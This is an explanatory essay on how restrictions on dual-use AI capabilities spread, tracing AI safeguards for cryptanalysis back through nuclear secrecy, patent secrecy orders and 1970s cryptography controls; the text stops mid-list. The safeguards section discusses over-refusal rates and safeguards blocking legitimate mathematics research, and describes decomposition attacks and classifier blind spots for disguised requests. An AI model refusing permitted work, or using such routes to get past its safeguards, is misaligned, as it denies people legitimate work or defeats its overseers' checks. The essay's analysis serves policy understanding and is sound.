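# How restrictions on dual-use AI capabilities spread from biology and cyber to cryptography and mathematics

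## What dual-use restrictions are and how they can spread

On 8 December 2026 the AI company Anthropic barred customers from using its Claude AI models to find new ways of breaking widely used cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments, private messages and software updates. In the same notice, *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*, it warned that its new safeguards may also block some research in number theory and computational complexity theory.

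A technology is dual-use when people can use it for both legitimate and harmful purposes. European law defines the term more narrowly, as having both civil and military uses (EUR-Lex, *Dual-use export controls*). The wider definition fits AI better, because the harmful user may be a thief or a small group with no military ties. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of a virus human antibodies recognise. A vaccine designer might ask it, but so might someone who wants a virus that antibodies miss, so the harm depends on who is asking and why. Cryptanalysis, the search for ways to break cryptography, is also dual-use. Criminals and spies profit from a broken code, but cryptographers trust a code only after many capable people have tried and failed to break it.

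A capability restriction is a rule or technical measure that limits what an AI model will do in a subject, or for whom. AI companies and governments applied such restrictions first to biology and chemistry, then to hacking, and in late 2026 to cryptanalysis. Governments had already tried for decades to contain dual-use technology, and their success varied widely, depending in large part on what they were trying to contain.

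### Four things a rule can restrict

The most obvious target for a restriction is a physical object, because it sits in one place and a customs officer can find and seize it. Governments keep control lists of goods, software and knowledge that may leave the country only with a licence. The EU's list follows international agreements such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime. The European Parliament's summary of the list gives categories ranging from nuclear materials and lasers to computers and "information security", which includes encryption.

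Knowledge is harder to control than physical goods because it is so easy to copy. A rule against publication works only if it takes effect before the paper appears. US export law treats published knowledge separately. The section headings in Lexaris' *15 CFR Part 734* include one provision for published material and another for material that arises from fundamental research. The second is the basis of the fundamental research exclusion, under which openly published basic research is normally free of export control. People who make a discovery can still choose to keep it to themselves. In a joint statement with its rival OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that the two companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and would not publish their methods.

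An owner who keeps control of a tool can decide which jobs it is used for. A supercomputer centre, for example, can turn away a project without confiscating anything or censoring anyone. The applicant can then look for another machine, so the refusal has little effect unless such machines are rare.

Other rules restrict who may do the work. The best-known American example is the deemed export rule. Under *§ 734.13 Export*, a regulation of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export. A professor who shows a controlled process to a visiting foreign student may therefore need a licence. The rule exempts permanent residents and people with protected status, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, which lists universities among the typical licence holders. The reasoning,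 according to the University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports*, is that working in a laboratory is an effective way to obtain sensitive technical information.

Most restrictions on AI capabilities are restrictions on access to a tool. The company runs the model on servers it controls, customers send requests over the internet, and the company decides which requests the model will answer. But these restrictions fit the category only loosely. The tool often produces knowledge, some of which nobody has written down before, so a refusal can prevent a result from existing as well as keep it from the wrong reader. A company that accepts some customers and turns away others is also regulating people. And the maker of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, cannot enforce a later restriction on the copies, just as a journal cannot recall an issue its subscribers already have.

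### How developers limit what a model will do

A developer first writes a usage policy and then builds layers of safeguards to enforce it, as *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes for Anthropic.

One layer is training the model to refuse. The developer collects both forbidden and permitted requests, has people or other models grade the answers, and adjusts the model's parameters to make highly graded answers more likely. After many rounds, the model declines most forbidden requests and still answers similar permitted ones. However, the forbidden knowledge remains in the model, and whether the model refuses depends on what the user types. Wybitul points out that users can lie about their job and purpose. Unlearning, a more drastic method, aims to remove the knowledge after training. Researchers have found it hard to define what to remove and to remove it without side effects, and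 many attempts masked the knowledge without erasing it.

A classifier is a separate model that checks requests and the main model's answers and blocks those in a forbidden category. It typically scores how likely each one is to fall in the category, and the system intervenes if a score passes a limit the developer has set. At Anthropic, the system can add an instruction that steers the answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer entirely. Staff also investigate patterns of violations and can warn the account holder or close the account.

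Setting a lower limit catches more misuse but also blocks more harmless work. Wybitul puts the share of queries that Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers refused by mistake at around 0.5%. At that rate, a service that receives a million harmless queries a day would refuse 5,000 of them. The classifier also has to run fast enough to check traffic as it passes, so developers tend to make it smaller than the model it guards. The smaller model may then miss a disguised request that the larger one can still interpret.

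Refusal training and classifiers both work poorly when a user splits a forbidden question into mundane ones that a student might ask. Wybitul calls this trick a decomposition attack and the resulting failure an under-refusal. Anthropic partly addresses the problem by summarizing individual interactions and then searching the summaries for conduct that looks harmful only in aggregate.

Another kind of remedy is verified access, which companies also call trusted access: users face fewer restrictions once the company has checked their identity and purpose. In Wybitul's design, the provider and a group of subject experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories by risk and choose the proof users must supply for each. Users need no proof for basic biology, an identity check for protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR, and a biosafety certificate for details of viral surface proteins. A classifier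 assigns each of the model's answers to a category, and the system checks whether the user has the required proof. It then delivers the answer, asks for the missing proof, or refuses.

Identity verification looks practical for biology. Wybitul estimates that a one-time check would cost under two dollars per user and, based on Anthropic's usage data, that only 0.85% of queries would meet any friction even if every question about pathogens required verification. The design was an untested proposal, and Wybitul concedes that it ties real names to requests, which invites surveillance, and would shut out legitimate researchers in countries where certificates are unavailable. It also requires a credential to check, which biologists who handle dangerous pathogens often have, while a number theorist may have only a university address and a list of papers.

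A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards. Before a release, the developer tests how much the model increases people's ability to, say, develop biological weapons, and adds the promised safeguards if the model has reached the threshold. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. Without a quantitative threshold and an outside auditor, the developer itself judges whether its model has reached the threshold.

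### Five ways a restriction can spread

"Spread" can mean at least five different things, and each of them can also run backwards.

When restrictions spread, most people probably think of them moving to a new field. The EU's 2021 export regulation is a clear example. According to EUR-Lex's summary, it introduced controls to prevent cyber-surveillance technology from being used to violate human rights, a different concern from missiles and reactors. Fields and items are also removed from control. The amendment that the European Parliament describes deletes entries from the control list as well as adding them.

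A restriction can expand within its field to cover more activities. Decomposition attacks, which split a harmful project into parts that are innocent on their own, give developers a reason to restrict the parts. Wybitul divides work with a dangerous pathogen into procurement, cultivation, purification and the use of special equipment, and proposes that experts rate each separately. The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention already follow this principle by listing the precursors of controlled compounds along with the compounds. Developers can also narrow a restriction when they learn which of their refusals were mistakes.

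A rule can spread to more people while its subject stays the same. For instance, Anthropic's cryptanalysis safeguards apply even to customers it had already vetted for security work. Verified access has the opposite effect, because it exempts people one at a time from a general refusal.

A restriction can also become stricter through enforcement, without any change in what the company forbids. In roughly increasing order of strictness, a company can state a rule in its usage policy, keep logs that staff may review, steer the model's answer, block the answer, or close the account. These changes are easy to miss from outside because a prohibition that nobody enforces may read the same as one backed by a classifier, though only the second will stop a researcher's work. Enforcement loosens when a company replaces a refusal with logging, which Wybitul suggests for cases where the classifier is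 unsure.

A voluntary rule may also become binding. A company can withdraw its own policy at any time, but a statute stays in force until a legislature or a court removes it. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute observed that companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the EU approached. Anthropic (2026) proposed in a June policy framework that the law require developers of the most capable models to test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, show how they had reduced them, publish the findings, and answer to an agency with authority to act on the results. A binding rule becomes voluntary again only through a repeal, an expiry date or a regulator that settles for guidance.

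These changes can happen independently. A company can put a stricter classifier on a field in the same week that it exempts several thousand vetted specialists, and the total amount of blocked work may then fall. The number of restricted fields is therefore a poor measure of how much research has been lost.

### Secret keys and public keys

In a secret-key method, the sender and the receiver share one key, which both scrambles and unscrambles the message. The standard method, in use since 2001, is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard. It puts data through 10, 12 or 14 rounds of scrambling, depending on the length of the key. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that cryptanalysts normally work on weakened versions with fewer rounds because the full cipher is so difficult to attack. News reports of an "attack on AES" therefore usually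 refer to these reduced versions, which nobody uses.

Two strangers who want to use a secret-key method first need a safe way to agree on the key. Public-key methods, which researchers first published in the 1970s, provide one. Each user has a public key that anyone may see and a private key that the user keeps secret. When a browser opens a secure web page, the website sends its public key, the two machines use public-key mathematics to agree on a fresh secret key, and a faster secret-key method protects everything after that. Public-key mathematics also underlies digital signatures, which let a browser check that it has reached the real site and let a phone check that an update came from its manufacturer.

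Modern cryptography relies on operations that are easy to do and hard to undo, but nobody has proved that the operations in use are hard to undo. Cryptographers rely instead on hardness assumptions, which are unproved beliefs that certain mathematical problems cannot be solved fast. Published estimates of how long an ordinary computer would need to break RSA, the most famous public-key method, range from billions of years in NIST's *What Is Post-Quantum Cryptography?* to trillions in Skuse's *The Mathematical Pillars of Post-Quantum Cryptography*. Both estimates assume the best published methods, so a faster method would lower them immediately.

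Public-key cryptography is more exposed than secret-key cryptography. There are countless ways to scramble data thoroughly, so a single trick that undid them all would be very surprising, but only a few structured operations let strangers agree on a secret in public. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) quotes the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who says that "Public-key cryptography is all number theory", while the secret-key kind is "so much nonlinear muddle". In 1995, the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo gave names to two possible worlds. In Cryptomania, public-key encryption is possible. In Minicrypt, secret-key encryption and digital signatures survive, but strangers cannot agree on a key in public. Our world currently looks like Cryptomania, but this has not been proved.

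### A small RSA example

Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described RSA in 1977. Its security depends on the difficulty of factoring, which means finding the prime numbers that multiply to give a known number. With small primes, the whole method can be written in a few lines. "Modulo" means keeping only the remainder after a division, so 17 modulo 5 is 2.

1. Alice picks two primes, 61 and 53, and keeps them secret. She multiplies them to get 3233, the modulus, which she publishes.
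2. She takes one from each prime, which gives 60 and 52, and finds the smallest number that both divide, 780. This also stays secret.
3. She publishes a second number, 17, which shares no factor with 780.
4. She looks for a private number that gives remainder 1 when she multiplies it by 17 and divides by 780. It is 413, because 17 × 413 = 7021 = 9 × 780 + 1.
5. Bob wants to send her the number 65. He computes 65¹⁷ modulo 3233, which is 2790, and sends that.
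6. Alice computes 2790⁴¹³ modulo 3233 and gets 65 back.

An eavesdropper, Eve, sees 3233, 17 and 2790. She needs 413 to take Alice's last step, and to work out 413 she needs 780, which comes from the two primes. So she factors 3233 by dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, until the sixteenth prime, 53, goes in exactly 61 times. She then repeats Alice's steps to get 60 and 52, then 780, then 413, then the message.

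Real RSA differs mainly in the size of its numbers. A common modulus has 2,048 binary digits, or 617 decimal ones, and is far too large to factor by trying primes in turn. Better methods exist, but no published one comes close to factoring a number that long. A fast factoring method would be a result in pure number theory, and it would let its discoverer read messages just as Eve does. RSA could also be broken even if factoring stayed hard, because nobody has proved that an attacker has to factor the modulus.

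### Elliptic curves, lattices and the post-quantum standards

The other main family of public-key methods uses discrete logarithms. The powers of 3 modulo 17 begin 3, 9, 10, 13, 5, 15, 11. Computing the fourth power, 13, is quick. Working out which power gives 13 is called finding a discrete logarithm, and because the powers don't rise steadily, there is no obvious way to narrow down the answer when the numbers are large. Elliptic-curve cryptography applies the same idea to points on a curve, using a rule for adding two points to get a third. Shortcuts make it easy to add a public starting point to itself a secret number of times, but recovering the secret number from the result is hard. For a typical 256-bit curve, computing the result takes a few hundred additions, while the best known general attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, a number with 39 digits.

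In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor found that a quantum computer, a machine that calculates with quantum states, could solve both factoring and discrete logarithms quickly if engineers managed to build one that was large and stable enough. Skuse illustrates the idea by factoring 15. The powers of 7 modulo 15 run 7, 4, 13, 1 and then repeat, so the period is 4. Half of 4 is 2, and 7² is 49. The numbers on either side of 49 are 48 and 50, and the largest factors they share with 15 are 3 and 5, which are the factors of 15. The quantum computer is needed only to find the period, and the rest is school arithmetic. A fast way to find such periods on an ordinary computer would therefore also break RSA.

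*Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC)* (Preneel, 2026) lists RSA and elliptic-curve methods among those the world would have to replace. The only change it gives for secret-key methods is doubling the key length.

The replacements, called post-quantum cryptography, are public-key methods designed to resist quantum computers and based on different mathematics from RSA and elliptic curves. Most of the first standards use lattices, which Quanta Magazine's *Cryptography's Future Will Be Quantum-Safe. Here's How It Will Work* (2022) describes as regular arrangements of dots in space. The underlying problem, learning with errors, hides a secret in equations that are all slightly wrong. Suppose the secret is the pair 3 and 5, and all arithmetic is modulo 17. Twice the first number plus seven times the second is 41, or 7 modulo 17. Four times the first plus the second is 17, or 0. The owner publishes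 8 and 16 instead, each off by one. An eavesdropper who solves the published equations by ordinary algebra gets 4 and 0, which is not the secret. With two unknowns she could test every pair, but real systems have hundreds of unknowns. In lattice terms, the published numbers mark a point near one of the dots, and the eavesdropper has to find the nearest dot.

NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, issued three final standards on 13 August 2024, according to its list of publications. FIPS 203 specifies a lattice method for agreeing on keys, and FIPS 204 specifies one for signatures. FIPS 205 makes signatures from hash functions, which turn any input into a short fingerprint that is hard to reverse, and serves as a fallback in case the lattice methods prove weak. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses they reported on 5 December do not affect these standards. But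 NIST says a new standard usually takes 10 to 20 years to reach full use. In the meantime, an adversary can record encrypted traffic and decrypt it once the means exist, a practice that security specialists call "harvest now, decrypt later".

NIST chose its standards by publishing 69 candidate methods and asking the world's cryptographers to break them. One candidate, SIKE, survived several years of scrutiny before researchers broke it in 2022 with about an hour of computation on a standard PC, as AI Frontiers recounts. They used the same skills a hostile codebreaker would have, and they broke SIKE before NIST had made it a standard.

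## Nuclear secrecy and secret inventions, 1939 to 1979

NIST tested its candidate codes by publishing them. Physicists in the 1930s also published their results openly, until a few began to fear what the next result might be. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann showed in Berlin that a neutron, an uncharged particle, can split the nucleus of a uranium atom. This splitting, called fission, releases a great deal of energy. If it also released neutrons, each could split another atom, causing a chain reaction. If each fission caused two more, 80 doublings would split about a kilogram of uranium.

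### Szilard's campaign and the French refusal

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933, before anyone knew of an element that could sustain one. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, the leading British physicists thought his reaction unworkable and suspected that he wanted the patent for the money.

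Szilard was in New York when he heard about fission in January 1939. He raised the question of secrecy with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who replied "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, the head of the main French group. As he recalled in *The Intellectual Migration*, he suggested that English, French and American physicists discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if uranium turned out to emit neutrons. He also told Joliot-Curie to expect a cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris, mentioning his fission work but not secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March the French published their discovery that fission releases neutrons.

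The Columbia group had found the same thing and estimated about two neutrons per fission. Some neutrons are always lost, so two would barely keep a reaction going. Szilard and his friend Edward Teller pressed Fermi to hold the results back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to delay the papers.

Szilard and another émigré, Victor Weisskopf, then cabled a more detailed plan to Paris. Laboratories would still send papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists and the editor of the *Physical Review* promised support. Niels Bohr also agreed, though he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military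 experts.

Joliot-Curie cabled back in early April that he favoured publishing at once. Smyth's official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, attributes his refusal to a single letter in the *Physical Review*, submitted before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Weart found several other reasons in Joliot-Curie's papers and his colleagues' recollections. Joliot-Curie disliked secrecy on principle, and he could hardly believe that every laboratory would honour an unprecedented pact that, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting. If others broke it, his team would lose the credit and perhaps its funding for nuclear power, which seemed much closer than a bomb.

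On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, so the estimate made a chain reaction look easier than it is. Physicists in Germany wrote to the education ministry and the War Office, and George Thomson decided to warn the British government. Weart concludes that the French paper prompted official research programmes in both countries.

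### What withholding achieved

Scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission when war broke out in September 1939, but the United States was neutral and its journals kept printing fission research. Szilard hoped that a new government committee on uranium would impose some secrecy. He suggested a fund to compensate young physicists for giving up publications their careers depended on. The government would not act, and in April 1940 an admiral observing one of the committee's meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

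Szilard had already withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor, and he began persuading others, one by one, to withhold their work. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson had measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and found that it would make an excellent moderator, the material in a reactor that slows neutrons without absorbing them. Slow neutrons split uranium more readily. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, but he complied when a senior colleague at Columbia eventually made the same request. At Princeton, Louis Turner had written a paper predicting that the common form of uranium would turn into a new fissionable element inside a reactor. The element was plutonium, which was used in the Nagasaki bomb. Szilard got Turner to delay publication by implying that an official effort to withhold papers was under way.

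This kind of persuasion failed when authors did not realise that their work was dangerous. In June 1940 Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley published the first step of the process Turner had predicted, because they had not connected it with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested. By then Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was setting up a review committee under the National Research Council. He asked journal editors to send it every paper related to fission, and its members read them by mail. They released the harmless papers and circulated the rest to a few researchers, promising that they would be published later under the original date. Within a few weeks the committee controlled American publication on fission. Quist notes in *Security Classification of Information* that it did so without any urging from the government.

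The carbon measurement is the best evidence that withholding worked. Later in 1940, German physicists made their own measurement, got it wrong and gave up on carbon. They turned to heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough of it. Weart and Quist both believe that the American figure could have changed the German project. Still, withholding the figure only left a German mistake uncorrected, and a better German experiment would have made the secrecy useless. The secrecy also misled British and exiled French physicists, who likewise regarded carbon as an unlikely choice.

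In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a physicist serving as a Red Army lieutenant, looked through recent foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union build one. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* adds that the army recalled him from the front in 1943, after Soviet intelligence had confirmed the Western project, so his inference was not Moscow's only evidence. Breit's committee had kept the contents of individual papers secret but had no way to hide that a whole field had stopped publishing.

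### Born secret

The US Army took over the bomb project in 1942 and allowed each worker to know only what the job required. After the war, the physicist Richard Tolman asked the editor of the *Physical Review* to publish research that authors had withheld. According to the accompanying statement, which APS News (2024) describes, the army wanted to make useful scientific information generally available when it was safe to do so.

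The first draft of what became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted technical information but not the basic science behind it. Members of Congress found it hard to separate the two, and early that year they learned of Soviet atomic espionage in the United States and Canada. The final act restricted both, through a new category called restricted data that covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power.

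Ordinary government information becomes classified when an official decides that it should be, but anything that fits the definition of restricted data is secret from the moment someone thinks of it. Officials can only release it. Lawyers call such information "born classified" or "born secret". These terms reflect an interpretation of the act. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted in Physics World, writes that the statute was "open to the interpretation" that weapons information is born secret whoever produces it.

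On that reading, the act also covers people who have never worked for the government. Quist gives the example of a physicist who works out restricted data at home. The act does not forbid the thinking, but it bars the physicist from telling anyone who lacks authorisation, and the physicist may not even have the right to keep the notes.

For three decades the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the US nuclear programme, enforced secrecy mostly by asking. In 1950 it asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed the printing plates and 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s the commission asked four companies to stop private research on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, and they did.

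The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept the category of restricted data but opened it to industry, because Congress wanted commercial nuclear power. Under the old test, the commission could release data only if publication would not adversely affect national security. The new test allowed some risk, as long as publication was "without undue risk". In 1955 the commission began issuing access permits to companies that wanted the data for civilian business. It also introduced a limited "L" clearance for less sensitive material, alongside the full "Q" clearance. This was an early form of verified access, and in late 2026 some people proposed similar clearances for AI work on cryptography.

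Under notices from 1967 and 1972, officials also let scientists explore new ways of separating isotopes, the different forms of an element, without classifying the work until a method showed a reasonable potential to produce practical quantities of bomb material. Like the capability thresholds that AI developers adopted much later, this rule tied restrictions to a level of performance.

### Secret patents

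A patent applicant has to describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make it, and the Patent Office then publishes the description. During both world wars, the United States kept some applications secret. By 1951, a peace treaty with Japan was about to end the wartime authority for this secrecy and release the inventions still under it, so Congress made the system permanent with the Invention Secrecy Act. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) explains how the system works.

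1. A group at the Patent Office screens incoming applications against a list of sensitive subjects. The current list is itself classified. The 1971 edition, which the government has released, includes chemical warfare agents but also solar generators and inflatable boats.
2. If an application matches, the office sends it to the relevant agency, such as the Navy or the Department of Energy.
3. If the head of the agency finds that disclosure would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order. A Patent Office notice in the Federal Register (2025) confirms that the commissioner has no discretion.
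4. While the order lasts, the office neither publishes the application nor grants a patent. The inventor, and anyone else who knows of the invention, may not disclose it. Violators risk a fine, prison and the loss of the patent.
5. The order expires after a year unless the government renews it. The inventor can petition against it, appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and seek compensation, a right that a House committee in 1980 called "more illusory than real".

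The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* gives the latest official count, 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of fiscal year 2024. The video *Your patent sucks* gives an unofficial figure of 6,543 for 2025. Agencies imposed 356 new orders and lifted 40 in fiscal 2024, compared with 45 new orders in 2020. Most orders cover the work of government employees and contractors, who know the rules when they start. None of the 356 went to a private inventor, but private inventors received 43 of the 85 new orders in 2018, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In the 1970s, the recipients included inventors of cryptographic devices.

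The act applies only to people who seek a patent, so it doesn't cover someone who publishes an idea and never applies. Even applicants may lawfully publish first, since patent law allows a grace period between disclosure and filing. Nestor argues that a 2013 reform widened these exceptions and made secrecy orders less effective, because an order cannot make secret what the inventor has already published.

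### United States v. Progressive

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to set off fusion, the joining of light nuclei. Bethe thought the basic idea of the atomic bomb had involved no secrets, but he said of the hydrogen bomb that "this time we have a real secret to protect" (quoted in Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy*, 2021). The secret was the Teller–Ulam design, the arrangement that makes the atomic explosion ignite fusion.

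In 1979 the journalist Howard Morland worked out the design of the hydrogen bomb from unclassified sources and wrote an article about it for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin. Physics Today's *the conundrums of atomic secrecy* notes that Morland had neither a security clearance nor access to restricted data. His drawings were still accurate enough that the government took him, his editors and the publisher to court.

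Government lawyers argued that the article contained restricted data and that the Atomic Energy Act barred anyone from communicating it. They said it didn't matter that each piece came from a public source, because the pieces became dangerous once combined. The magazine replied that the information was already public and the First Amendment protected its right to print it. American courts are very reluctant to stop publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to do so for the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

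Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction, which blocked the magazine from publishing the article until a full trial. He doubted that the article would let anyone build a hydrogen bomb at home, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would harm free speech, while wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear war.

The injunction bound only the people in the case. In September 1979, while an appeal was pending, a Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that contained essentially the same information. The information was no longer secret, so the government dropped the suit, and *The Progressive* published its article.

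Warren's order was a preliminary ruling by a trial court, so it settled little, and no higher court ever decided whether the law can make private people's own reasoning secret. The government's best argument is that a bomb design is equally dangerous whoever works it out. The arguments against secrecy are that people who reason from public facts cannot easily tell when they have arrived at restricted data, and that a design one journalist could reconstruct was probably within reach of a foreign weapons laboratory. According to Quist, the case remains the only one in which the government sued a private party who refused to keep restricted data secret.

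The government still has the power. A 1998 regulation lets the Department of Energy classify privately generated information only if the Secretary or Deputy Secretary personally makes the decision in writing. The secretary first used the regulation on 26 June 2001, to classify private research into separating isotopes with lasers.

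## Controls on cryptography, 1975 to 2000

When the courts considered whether a journalist could print the design of a hydrogen bomb, American cryptographers were already arguing with the government about whether they could publish mathematics. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had a near-monopoly on cryptography in the United States until about 1970, when banks and computer companies began to want their own encryption.

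In 1975 the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) proposed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a secret-key method that IBM had designed and then changed on the NSA's advice. The key had been shortened from 128 bits in IBM's original version to 56 in the standard, so some academics suspected the NSA of weakening it on purpose. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, and the RSA public-key system followed in 1977.

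### The Meyer letter

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society to which he belonged. The society had published papers on cryptography and planned to hear more at a symposium at Cornell University that October. Meyer warned that this might break the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), under which the State Department licensed weapons exports. The regulations covered cryptographic devices and technical data about them, and foreigners would read the papers and attend the symposium. Meyer gave only his home address, but a reporter for *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA.

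The warning was plausible because the rules were broad. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) explains that "technical data" included any unclassified information that someone could use to design or make an item on the munitions list. One appeals court observed that the basic principles of the diesel engine would qualify, because the list included military trucks. A wilful violation could bring a $100,000 fine and two years in prison.

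On the advice of MIT's lawyers, Ronald Rivest stopped mailing out the RSA paper. Stanford's lawyers told a graduate student that the university might not pay for his legal defense, although it would pay for a professor's. The session on 10 October went ahead, with faculty advisers presenting some of the students' papers. According to Stanford CIS, it featured work by Hellman and his students Steve Pohlig and Ralph Merkle. Rivest gave his talk, and MIT resumed mailing the paper. The government took no action, and a Senate inquiry later found that Meyer had written the letter on his own initiative.

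In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the president's science adviser that the regulations were unconstitutional where they required scientists to get permission before disclosing cryptographic ideas they had developed privately. The opinion was internal and did not bind the courts, and lawyers at the NSA and the Defense Department disagreed with it. The government kept it from the public until a House subcommittee released it in February 1980.

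### Two secrecy orders

The NSA also used secrecy orders under the Invention Secrecy Act. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (House Committee on Government Operations, 1980) describes two orders from April 1978, both against inventors outside the government.

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had invented an encryption device that protected computers from intruders. The Patent Office's order barred him from discussing it with anyone except government agents, under penalty of two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. He learned of the order by telephone, while students waiting to see him could hear his side of the call. He had already described some of the work in a grant proposal, and the departmental secretary may have sent his technical report to anyone who asked for it. The order still required him to name everyone he had given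 it to. His chancellor protested, newspapers covered the story, and the Patent Office withdrew the order in June, after about eight weeks. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, said that middle managers had made the decision and that the material had already appeared in print.

The other order covered an inexpensive voice scrambler for telephones and radios, invented by Carl Nicolai and colleagues in Seattle. This time the NSA's reviewers disagreed, and Inman himself chose secrecy because he thought the agency should "err on the side of national security". The Army's reviewer had advised against an order, according to Reason's *Data Privacy*, but the inventors did not know that and could not find out who was responsible for the order. They took their story to *Science*, and the Patent Office lifted the order in October 1978. Inman later complained that the publicity had helped them market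 the scrambler.

After these cases the NSA required a board of senior employees to approve any request for a secrecy order. By 1980 it had only seven orders in force, six of them on inventions more than 40 years old. The law had not changed, so the agency's restraint depended on its own procedures and its dislike of bad publicity.

### Control through grants

In April 1977 two NSA officials visited the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, and suggested that a presidential directive gave their agency control over all cryptographic work. NSF staff had looked for such a directive two years earlier and found none that covered research. The officials said they would have to get a law passed. The NSF agreed to let the NSA review cryptography proposals, but it would not accept a recommendation against funding unless the NSA gave reasons.

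In August 1980 the NSF told Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of RSA, that it would not fund part of his proposal. Inman telephoned the next day to offer NSA money. Adleman did not want it, because he feared the NSA might classify his results and cut off his funds if he objected. Inman told *Science* that he had simply picked two good proposals, Adleman's and one of Rivest's, to start a grants programme. But *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein 1982) reports that the NSA had judged that open publication of the probable results would seriously harm national security.

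Adleman's work was hard to separate from ordinary mathematics. Rivest said it concerned what makes a computation hard or easy, a central question in computer science. Landau, in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, asked whether the NSA meant to suppress research on factoring, a problem schoolchildren learn to solve. The White House eventually decided that both the NSA and the NSF would fund cryptography. Adleman got his NSF grant on the condition that he report any results that might need classification and delay publishing them for up to 60 days while officials reviewed them.

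### The NSA's reasons

Inman explained the NSA's position in a speech in January 1979. The agency could break some foreign codes, and if American academics discovered and published the same techniques, the governments using those codes might realise they were weak and replace them. Published research could also expose weaknesses in American codes. The NSA could not replace its equipment quickly. Wallerstein notes that some machines in use in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, and that the agency was designing new ones to last until 2030.

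The intelligence at stake was valuable. Pierce credits codebreakers with giving the US Navy a decisive advantage at Midway in 1942 and revealing confidential Soviet negotiating positions during the 1972 arms talks.

The NSA gave its staff much the same account in lectures from 1981 that have since been declassified. The main worry was that talented academics would "educate" foreign targets, who would then improve their codes. Damage to American codes seemed possible but less likely. The lecturer described attempts to compare cryptography with nuclear weapons as half-hearted, because the public saw no comparable danger. He also acknowledged that cheap commercial equipment might protect military calls that would otherwise go unencrypted for years.

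Critics of the NSA thought weak civilian encryption was the greater danger. Landau gives the example of 1972 and 1973, when the Soviet Union bought record amounts of American grain with the help of intercepted calls to and from the Department of Agriculture. Inman replied that he had shown the House intelligence committee documented cases in which the United States had lost valuable intelligence because of publication. He could not describe these cases in public, so his critics could not judge how serious or frequent they were.

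### The Public Cryptography Study Group

Inman wanted a legal power like the one the Atomic Energy Act gave the government over nuclear information, but he preferred an arrangement that researchers would accept. At his request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its nine members were mostly mathematicians and computer scientists, and included Davida and the NSA's general counsel. None of them obtained a security clearance for the work, so they had to accept the threat without seeing classified evidence of it. In May 1980 they voted 7 to 1 to consider a system of restraint before publication.

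The group rejected compulsory review, partly because it could not assess the need for secrecy, and in early 1981 it recommended a voluntary trial.

1. The NSA would consult the professional societies and announce which research areas it wanted to see.
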